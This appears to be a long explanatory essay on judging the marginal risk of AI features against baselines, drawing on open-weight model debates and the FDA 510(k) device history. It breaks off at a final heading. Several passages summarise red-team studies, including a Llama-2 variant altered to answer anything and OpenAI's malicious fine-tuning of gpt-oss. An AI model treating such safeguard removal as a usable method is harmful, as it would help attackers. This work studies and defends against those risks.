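# Judging the marginal risk of AI product features when similar capabilities already exist elsewhere

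## What marginal risk means, and why a feature is more than a capability

Marginal risk is the difference between the expected harm with a product and the expected harm without it. AI companies rely on this idea, often without naming it, when they answer objections to a new feature by saying that people can already do the same thing with other tools. Suppose a photo app adds a button that redraws the people in a picture. Critics warn that users will make humiliating fakes of people they know, and the company replies that free software has allowed this for years, so the button adds no risk. The company may be right, but that depends on what users would have done without the button, which the existence of free software alone does not establish.

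### Risk with and without a comparison

Risk here means expected harm, which is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on monitoring the risk of AI systems, uses this definition and treats risk as dependent on context. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a source. Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, the situation the assessor compares the product with.

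Suppose people in one country make 10,000 humiliating fakes a year with the tools they already have, and every fake is equally harmful. After the launch, people make 4,000 fakes a year with the new button, and the country's total rises to 11,000. The button's absolute risk is 4,000 fakes a year. Its marginal risk is 1,000, because the other 3,000 come from existing misusers, who would have used another tool. The extra 1,000 come from new misusers, who would not have made fakes without the button. The company's reply would be true only if existing misusers made all 4,000.

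*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) expresses marginal risk as ΔR = R_new − R_baseline and treats a negative result as a reduction in risk. R has separate entries for safety, privacy, fairness and so on, so a product can be better than the baseline in one respect and worse in another.

An increase of 1,000 fakes is also an increase of 10 percent, but the percentage is less useful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Both figures depend on the baseline of 10,000 fakes, which depends on whether the assessor imagines a world without modern AI or one that already contains the most dangerous models available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* draws this distinction.

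Uplift is narrower than marginal risk. It is the improvement in a person's success at a harmful task when they have the system, compared with the tools they had before. Researchers measure it in uplift studies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as comparisons between people who attempt a task with an AI system and people who attempt it with, for instance, only the internet. Uplift can be zero while marginal risk is large. If the free software already produced equally convincing fakes for anyone who tried, the button would give no uplift, but it could still add 1,000 fakes a year by leading more people to try.

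### Why assessors prefer to compare

Some older industries estimate total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Engineers can work to such limits because they have long records of how often components fail. AI developers have no such records, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, acknowledges in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that their estimates are mostly qualitative or rest on expert opinion.

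Comparing two situations avoids part of this difficulty. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence from which to estimate their probability. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that an assessor can sometimes tell which of two situations is riskier without knowing how risky either is. The same is true of more ordinary risks. Chen and colleagues describe an organisation that has two people score every application and now wants to replace one of them with a language model. Nobody knows which past applications deserved to succeed, so nobody can compute either arrangement's error rate. In other cases the truth takes years to emerge, is too expensive to establish, or stays hidden because an organisation would rather not record how well its staff perform. It is much easier to obtain the outputs of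 two systems on the same inputs.

Comparison also suits the launch decision because a company can affect only the difference its feature makes, not the 10,000 fakes that people make with other tools. This approach has a precedent in European transport regulation, where the GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

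The baseline still has to be estimated. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then adds what the models contribute. An error in the baseline becomes an error in the marginal risk. A small marginal risk also does not mean that the baseline is acceptable. Chen and colleagues assume that an existing system carries tolerable risk, but they admit that people often think so only because it has not yet failed badly or because they have nothing better.

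Some critics reject the whole approach. In the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, one writer attacks the standing that the concept has gained in institutions and "the way it justifies unacceptable risk-taking". The writer imagines three developers, each independently 80 percent likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. With only two developers, it is still 96 percent. Each developer can therefore truthfully put its marginal risk at about three percentage points, although it would probably cause the disaster if it were the only one. Small increments can also build up over time, which Bengio and colleagues warn of and the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". The objection is sound against anyone who treats a low marginal risk as proof of safety, but it is weaker against the narrower use of the concept, which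 is to find out whether a particular launch would make matters worse.

### The same model in two products

A capability is what a system can do for a person who uses it well. A feature is a capability as a product offers it, with its interface, price, audience, settings and safeguards. People who say "other tools already do this" are usually talking about a capability, but the company wants to launch a feature. Two products can use the same image-editing model and still offer different features.

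| | Program to download | Button in a social app |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free, but it needs a powerful computer | Free on any phone |
| Reach | People who go looking for it | Everyone who has the app |
| Skill needed | Installing software and writing instructions | One tap |
| Default setting | Absent until somebody installs it | On for every account |
| Where the output appears | The user's own disk | In public, under the original photograph |
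| Who is watching | Nobody | The company, if it chooses to |

The capability is identical in both columns, yet few people would expect the two products to do equal harm. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a change in a model's surroundings, such as its users, the rules that apply to it or the oversight available, can significantly alter its risk even if its capabilities stay the same. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish the release of a model from access to it, which they say depends on the resources a person needs, how technically usable the system is, and its utility. If a developer puts a very large model online for anyone to download, most people will still be unable to run it.

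What a company builds around a model sometimes changes the capability as well. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joined a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. A company that adds such tools cannot defend its product by pointing to what the model can do alone. But Goemans and colleagues also note that most products built on leading models do not meaningfully extend what AI can do. For an ordinary consumer feature, the company will often be right that the capability already exists elsewhere, so the argument has to be about price, reach, defaults and the other rows of the table.

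Current practice is not well suited to judging features. The Frontier Model Forum reserves its members' special safety frameworks for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". This test is reasonable for chemical weapons, where the worry is a determined person who would put up with a slightly awkward interface. It is much less informative about a button that millions of casual users will see. Ziosi and colleagues find that many company frameworks concentrate on what models can do and cover less systematically how a company configures them, who gets access and what the models connect to.

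### How an old capability can do new harm

Convenience brings in new misusers. Any harmful task takes some time, money or skill and carries some risk of embarrassment or detection. This friction deters many people, though rarely those who are determined. Bengio and colleagues note that when hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face take down a model, they create a significant barrier for many casual misusers, although a motivated person can still find a copy. If removing a download link deters casual misusers, adding a prominent button presumably attracts some. Fame can also attract them. Williams and colleagues suggest that a would-be misuser may not know which model is the most dangerous and may turn to the best-known one, so a famous company that relaxes its safeguards can add to misuse even when a more dangerous but less noticed model exists elsewhere.

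The more people use a product, the more harm it can do, even if nobody misuses it. Williams and colleagues expect the harm from bad health advice, or from chatbots that worsen a user's mental state, to grow with the number of users. If one conversation in a million ends in serious harm, a product with a million conversations a day harms about one person a day, and a product with a hundred million harms about a hundred. The existence of an equally flawed rival excuses this harm only to the extent that the same people would have had the same conversations with the rival. Very wide use may also have effects that no test of a single model could predict. Goemans and colleagues give the example of one or two models becoming dominant, so that a subtle flaw in them appears everywhere at once.

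Defaults reach people who never chose the capability. A person who opens an app to crop a picture may accept a suggested edit without much thought. Another who posts a holiday photograph may find altered versions of it in the replies, as some users of the social network X did in 2026 with the image editing of its chatbot, Grok. This kind of harm is incidental, meaning that it comes to or through people who encountered the capability during ordinary use. The free program elsewhere was never an alternative for accidental users, because they would not have looked for it. A company can anticipate much of this harm if it considers unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not draw up misuse scenarios systematically.

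A feature can also reduce harm by drawing people from an unguarded tool to a guarded one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for patterns of abuse and mark output as artificial, while the developer of a downloadable model, as Tse and colleagues explain, can no longer track the model once people have copies. In the earlier example, the company might add a filter that blocks half of the 4,000 fakes made with the button. If everyone the filter blocks gives up, the button produces 2,000 fakes and other tools produce 7,000, for a total of 9,000, which is 1,000 below the baseline. If the existing misusers instead return to their old tools, they make another 1,500 fakes there, and the total is 10,500, which is 500 above the baseline. Whether the marginal risk is positive or negative therefore depends on displacement, the move to another tool when one is blocked,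 and a test of the filter alone cannot show which it is.

### Who has to decide

A launch review inside the company is normally the earliest of these judgements, and the only one that can easily change the product. The reviewers must decide, based on forecasts, whether to launch, delay, restrict the feature or add safeguards. They may work for a company that did not build the model. Goemans and colleagues argue that a firm whose product makes a model significantly more capable is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility for managing the risk. Reviewers may also have to record their reasons, because some rules, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, require developers to explain why they went ahead.

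A regulator must decide whether the product meets a standard that applies to everyone, and it may have to set that standard first. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A regulator can also add up the marginal risks across a whole industry, which individual companies have little reason to do.

A court generally hears a case after someone has been hurt, and it has to decide about one injury and one company's conduct. An expected number of extra fakes per year does not settle that. In the illustration without the filter, three in four of the fakes made with the button would have existed anyway, but a court cannot tell from that figure which ones.

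## Describing the harm: the six-step method from the open-weights debate

The first worked-out method for judging marginal risk came from the dispute over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) traces that dispute to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared mass-produced disinformation. Later releases gave critics more evidence. Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and users easily bypassed its filters against pornography. In March 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers under a licence, and copies soon leaked. Researchers began to test what a malicious person could do with a downloaded model, and some of the results were alarming. But they seldom checked how much the same person could have got from a search engine or from a closed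 model, which stays on its developer's servers.

### Dangerous answers without a comparison

One of these studies came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play a bioterrorist seeking the 1918 influenza virus. They put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B. The ordinary version almost always refused, while one that outside developers had altered to answer anything nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained everything needed in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. The altered version had cost about $200 to make, compared with an estimated $3–6 million to train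 such a model from scratch. The team concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were.

This design measures how much a model's refusals matter and how cheaply somebody can remove them. It cannot measure what the model adds beyond what the internet already offers, because no group worked with a search engine alone and participants could search the web alongside the chatbots. Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was online anyway. They replied that language models spare non-experts the work of finding and understanding it, and help people judge quickly whether an idea is workable: "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." This is plausible, but they did not test it.

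### The six steps, worked on one example

Kapoor and colleagues wanted claims of this kind stated so that others could check them. They adapted their method from threat modelling, in which computer security specialists set out who might attack a system, how, and against what defences. One of their two worked examples is sexual images that people make by altering photographs of others without their consent. This example resembles the photo app in the previous section, because defenders of a new tool can always answer that people have been able to make such images with Photoshop for years.

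The first step is threat identification, in which the assessor describes the particular misuse, how someone would carry it out, who would do so, and what resources they have. "Cybersecurity" is too broad a label for this step because it covers both writing malware and searching for software flaws, which need separate analyses. In the example, the misusers are individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who make images of people they know and of public figures.

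The assessor then describes the existing risk, meaning the harm that occurs without open models. In this case, that harm was already serious. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and simpler face-swapping programs became popular in the decade before the paper. Users of one Telegram bot generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Some people who misused these tools extorted their victims.

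The third step is to examine existing defences. The older software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely, so there was little hope of stopping people from getting it. Social media platforms could still limit the spread of the images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinated removals across platforms.

Earlier studies had mostly skipped the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues found that a user can adapt an open image model to produce sexualised pictures of a specific person, and that once somebody shares the adapted model, people without expertise can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Developers of closed models can block such requests, but users of open models can get round the blocks. The evidence also included incidents with real victims, so it did not depend on laboratory tests.

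Next the assessor estimates the ease of defence, considering both existing and new measures. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so preventing their spread is generally not feasible. It is more realistic to act against models tailored for this purpose and against distribution of the images. Lawmakers had proposed penalties, but anonymous and encrypted channels made their effect hard to predict.

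In the last step, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues expected that people would keep misusing models already in circulation even if future ones had strong safeguards, and that misuse could move to small platforms if the large ones acted against it.

They concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of this harm and that defending against it seemed hard. Although Photoshop already existed, open models had added to the risk by letting more people make convincing images. The 25 authors include staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all have an interest in open models, so the group was not looking for reasons to restrict them.

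They reached a different conclusion about their other example, automated searching for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, attackers had long had automated tools, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. But they wrote in February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. An assessor in 2026 would have to check both assumptions again.

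### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, one for each common type of misuse, on whether they had covered each step.

| Type of misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
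| Disinformation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biological weapons (the MIT study) | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Voice-cloning scams | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Altered intimate images | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six of the seven were incomplete, and four offered no adequate evidence of marginal risk. The complete one, on child sexual abuse material, first measured a baseline. Photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 percent of such material on the forums studied. It then showed that most of the computer-generated images came from Stable Diffusion models, and described the extra work that a surge in such images would cause for moderators and police.

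Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. They did not require the studies to compare open models with anything, so some low scores reflect questions the original researchers never set out to answer. Still, the scores mean that most of these studies do not, on their own, prove that open models had made matters worse.

### What thin evidence can justify

Kapoor and colleagues describe the research as insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of several kinds of misuse. On biology, they point to two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding relevant information, and they add that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack. Those results applied to the models available at the time. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons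 Risk*, argue that reassuring assessments can be systematically wrong. Many assessors assume that would-be attackers lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not convey. As a counterexample, Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

Limited evidence is a bigger problem when a decision can't be reversed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy or make sure that every copy receives a safety update. Harm from published weights can therefore continue after better evidence arrives, whereas a company that can withdraw its product can stop the harm at that point.

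Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this. They list the inability to withdraw a model among the distinctive properties of open models, and they admit that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions. It offers no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because users can defeat its safeguards too. These points are fair, but they do not establish who must prove what when the evidence is poor. Better measurement alone cannot settle that, because people who agree on the evidence may still disagree about how much doubt is acceptable before an irreversible step.

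The American government soon took up the same approach. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that an executive order had required. Its *Background* chapter, which sets out the method, counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technologies such as search engines or smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. The last condition makes the baseline move with each new open release, which complicates the choice of baseline. NTIA also warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, but companies tend to leave this out when they borrow the argument.

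NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", to monitor the evidence, and to keep the option of restricting some models later. The agency acknowledged that the evidence was not strong. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its view that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of model performance. NTIA also recognised the risk that, under its plan, evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after that model was released.

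### A developer plays the attacker

OpenAI tried to obtain such evidence in advance when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers usually tested a model in the form they released, although a determined attacker would modify it first. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then did what such an attacker might do and trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with human experts.

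In biology, the modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models. The unmodified version added less because, on most tests, another open model already scored at or near its level. The modified model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests and about as well, on average, on a set that OpenAI ran with SecureBio. In cybersecurity, the additional training made little difference. No version outperformed o3, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of the release to be small, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

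Wallace and colleagues' comparison was uneven, but mostly in a direction that supports their conclusion. They did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models. But they used small training sets and simple tools, and a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. They also compared the models only on test scores, while acknowledging that models may differ in how easy they are to run or modify. Judged by the six steps, the study is strong on the threat, the comparison and the uncertainties, but it has little on how often such attacks occur or how well existing defences work. Wallace and colleagues also urge developers to consider absolute risk, so that risk does not creep up over a series of releases.

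The models in these results are now well over a year old. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of leading open-weight models estimate what an attacker could turn the model into and compare the result with what is already available, as OpenAI did. They find that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially.

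### The quarrel of July 2026

In July 2026 AI companies disagreed publicly about open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. On 24 July, amid reports that American officials were considering restrictions, 25 companies and organisations published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands. They favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Google and OpenAI joined them within days, leaving Anthropic as the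 only leading developer to decline, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in the company's *Our position on open-weights models*. He denies ever seeking a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

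Both sides accept that a developer cannot take weights back. They disagree about how easy defence is and when somebody must produce the evidence. A rule that waits for demonstrated harm works reasonably well for a product that its maker can withdraw, but for weights it leads to the trap that NTIA described. Testing before release avoids the trap, but a capability test will not show how much a release adds unless somebody runs the same test on the alternatives. Both sides also have a stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say this could amount to regulatory capture.

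### From a model to a feature

Kapoor and colleagues could largely leave out the interface, audience and settings, because anyone who downloads a model chooses these. When a company launches a feature, the company makes those choices. If its reviewers do not write them down, they will assess the capability and miss most of what the launch changes.

For the photo app's button, the threat description should start with how many users will have the button on the first day, how old they are, and what they normally use the app for. It should also cover the people in the photographs, who may not use the app. Kapoor and colleagues restricted their framework to intentional misuse, so reviewers have to add incidental harm.

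The entry on the interface should record each action a user must take to get the finished picture, including any payment or login, and whether the user has to write a request or can tap a suggestion. It should also record whose photographs the button works on, because a button that works only on the user's own uploads poses a different threat from one that appears beside every stranger's picture.

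The output channel is where the result goes. A picture saved to a phone harms nobody until its owner shares it, while one that appears automatically under the original reaches the victim's friends at once. Reviewers should note who sees the result, whether it carries a label, and whether the person shown can have it removed. For settings, they should record whether the button is on by default, who can switch it off, and whether people can refuse to let others edit their pictures. They should also list the filters and their state on launch day, not the state planned for later.

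These entries make the threat specific enough for comparison. "Users may create harmful images" is too vague. A usable version would describe a pupil with a free account and no editing skill who takes a classmate's public photograph, makes a humiliating version in under a minute, and posts it where the whole class will see it. Reviewers can then assess the existing risk by asking how often pupils already do this and with which programs. Separately, they can test whether those programs are a real alternative for this pupil.

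The entries also affect the steps on defence. A platform that scans uploaded pictures may not scan the ones its own button produces, so a new feature can bypass a defence that worked against the older tools. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the company can change or withdraw the button overnight, though it cannot recall pictures that people have already copied. Reviewers should single out any assumption that, if false, would reverse their conclusion. One such assumption for this button is that most pupils who would misuse it already own a computer powerful enough to run the free program and know how to install it.

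## Choosing the baseline

Once reviewers have described the harm, they have to decide what to compare the feature with, and their choice can change the result several-fold. In the earlier illustration, the photo app's button raised the number of humiliating fakes in one country from 10,000 to 11,000 a year. Suppose people there made 6,000 fakes in 2023 and would make only 2,000 a year today if nobody had AI tools. Reviewers could then truthfully report that the total with the button is 9,000 higher than in a world without AI, 5,000 higher than in 2023, or 1,000 higher than it would be without the launch.

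### Five possible comparisons

A comparison with no AI shows how much AI tools as a whole have added to the problem. Most of the 9,000 extra fakes come from other companies' products, so the figure is more useful to a legislature than to a company deciding whether to approve one button. It tends to favour people who want restrictions, because it is the largest of the three. But it can favour a company whose AI replaces human work that nobody did very well, as may happen with the scoring of applications that Chen and colleagues describe. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, puts the burden of proof on lawmakers, arguing that they should not depart from existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI "relative to existing computer systems". As long as the research is unsettled, this position spares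 those companies new rules.

Comparing current harm with harm in a fixed, documented past year shows whether the problem has grown since then. This helps regulators and victims, because later products cannot change the baseline. It also helps companies that launched before that year, because the baseline already includes harm from their products. A 2023 baseline, for example, counts the early misuse of Stable Diffusion as normal. Someone who wants a lenient test can therefore choose a year when harm was already high.

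The company's previous version is a natural baseline for an upgrade, and it shows whether the product as a whole has become more dangerous. However, this baseline makes a company look better if its previous version was already harmful. It can also obscure the harm from a new feature when other changes in the same release reduce harm. If an update adds both the button and a filter that prevents 700 fakes from being made with the app's older tools, the release as a whole adds only 300 fakes, although the button adds 1,000.

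Comparing the feature with the best competing product shows whether a user of that product would gain anything by switching. This baseline favors companies that release later, especially if an earlier entrant was careless. Several AI companies' safety policies let them consider a competitor's weaker safeguards when they set their own. "Best" is also ambiguous, and the baseline is more lenient if the word means the rival that makes the most convincing fakes than if it means the one with the best safeguards.

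The last candidate is the same product without the feature, which shows what the launch itself would change. This baseline favours a company that launches in small steps, because if it splits a feature into five updates, each one will look minor even when their combined effect is large.

A baseline set in the present also needs a rule for which products to include. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the question of whether to count a company's own AI systems or only its competitors'. Suppose the photo app launches its button in March for users' own pictures and extends it to strangers' pictures in September. If the company's own products count, the fakes made since March become part of the existing risk, and the company benefits from harm it caused. Counting systems that competitors are only expected to launch is even worse, because each company could then justify acting recklessly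 by saying that the others soon will.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort the baselines that large AI developers use into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' frontier safety policies, which set out how a company will handle severe risks from its most advanced models, and found that developers do not consistently specify which type they mean. A phrase such as "little marginal risk" is therefore hard to interpret, because it may mean that a model adds little to what people could do in 2023, or only that it adds little to what they can do with the models already available.

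The policies used different baselines in June 2025, according to a survey by the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before considering safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with the tools and information then available, including open-weight models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other companies' leading models. Amazon looked for a material uplift over public research and existing tools. A model that matched a competitor's dangerous model could therefore have been flagged as a risk under Anthropic's test but not Meta's, even if both companies agreed on what it could do. In 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still listed the choice of baseline as an open problem and warned that shifting baselines could create a false sense of safety.

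Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that drive risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A company can do the first two on its own. The third is much harder because someone has to track the aggregate risk, which no single company controls.

### How small increases add up

Alaga and Chen's main concern about post-AI baselines is that each new model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose a regulator approves any product that raises the number of fakes by no more than 10 percent. Ten products then launch one after another, and each raises the current total by 10 percent.

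| Product | Fakes a year before launch | Fakes it adds | Increase over the latest total | Increase over the original 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 11,000 | 1,100 | 10% | 21% |
| 5th | 14,641 | 1,464 | 10% | 61% |
| 8th | 19,487 | 1,949 | 10% | 114% |
| 10th | 23,579 | 2,358 | 10% | 159% |

All ten products pass, and the country ends up with almost 26,000 fakes a year, about 2.6 times the original number (1.1 to the tenth power). The test also becomes more lenient with each product, so the tenth can add more than twice as many fakes as the first. A limit of 1,000 fakes per product would slow the growth, but ten products would still double the total.

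If the regulator fixes the baseline at the original 10,000, the second product fails because it would bring the total to 21 percent above the start. This works only if the regulator counts everything that has happened since the baseline date. If it instead measured each product separately against the original world, each might add 10 percent, and all ten would pass again. Successive versions of one language model are easier to handle, because a new version can usually do what its predecessors did and somewhat more. Testing the newest version against the tools of 2023 therefore captures most of the accumulated change. When the features are separate and come from different companies, someone has to work out their combined effect.

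If there is a fixed limit on total harm and the first product uses up the whole allowance, the regulator must refuse the second even if it is no more harmful. Companies would then have a reason to launch early, unless the regulator could divide the allowance among them or make the first company reduce its share of the harm.

Poor measurement makes accumulating risk harder to notice. Ten studies in a row may find no significant difference if each is too small to detect a 10 percent increase. Williams and colleagues expect safety standards to erode faster if companies also misjudge their marginal risk.

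### Ninety-five ancestors of a hip implant

American regulators have judged medical devices by comparison for decades. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that this means at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Congress created the system in 1976, when many devices were already in use. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a 1990 law let manufacturers also cite devices marketed after 1976. A device could then qualify through its similarity to one that had qualified the same way. The Institute of Medicine also found that these reviews generally did not require evidence that a device was safe or effective.

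*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace one chain of such comparisons back to its origin, through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain led to the ASR XL, a replacement hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal socket, made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study.

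The chain ended with three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes the finding that all three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips. The McKee-Farrar's usual problem was loosening. According to *Revision Arthroplasty for Bilateral McKee-Farrar Hip Prostheses 48 Years Following Implantation*, its use declined as a metal-on-plastic design became popular by the mid-1970s. Although the patient in that report kept a pair for 48 years, the design failed too often.

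The ASR XL also differed from its predecessors. According to RAPS, its surface and metal-on-metal joint resembled those of earlier devices, and its ball was larger but roughly similar in size. No earlier device had combined all three features. Researchers call this a split predicate, and it means there is no earlier device to compare with the combination itself.

In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of patients with an ASR XL had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year. *Framing the failure of medical implants* dates the first Australian reports of high failure rates for ASR hips to 2007, the year before the American clearance. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the difference was visible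 in Australian data after nine months.

The chain of comparisons began with bad devices, so drift from one device to the next was only part of the problem. Comparing the ASR XL directly with the McKee-Farrar, a fixed baseline from the 1960s, would not have stopped it. Comparing it with the ordinary metal-on-plastic hips of 2008 would have been a stricter test, so the newest baseline is not always the most lenient. Where safety has improved, using an old baseline means accepting products that today's users would be right to reject.

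Surgical meshes have long chains too. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found that meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 had a median of 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations, and that one had 165. A manufacturer could even cite a device that another company had voluntarily recalled, as long as the FDA had not formally removed it from the market and no court had ruled against it. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4 percent of devices have a recalled predicate. It also reports disagreement about whether this discredits the whole route or only its use for high-risk or technically complex devices. Metal-on-metal hips were in the high-risk class, for which Congress had always intended a stricter review.

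The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* records that manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips have had to go through full premarket approval since May 2016, but the general problem of comparing new devices with earlier ones is harder to fix. Policy & Medicine's *Institute of Medicine Report Medical Devices and the Public’s Health* (2011) reported the Institute's conclusion that year that the 510(k) route could not become a real safety evaluation while the standard remained equivalence to "any previously cleared device". In 2018 the FDA considered refusing predicates (the earlier devices used for comparison) more than ten years old, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FDA to Overhaul Medical Device Approval Process*. Such a rule would limit the age of each predicate, but a chain of predicates could still go back much further.

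*The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques* notes that metal-on-metal hip implants often gained approval as equivalent to established systems while their makers advertised them as innovations for younger patients. Similarly, if an AI company tells its reviewers that a feature adds nothing to existing tools but tells its customers that they have never seen anything like it, the advertisement is evidence against the risk assessment.

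### What French regulators accept as a comparison

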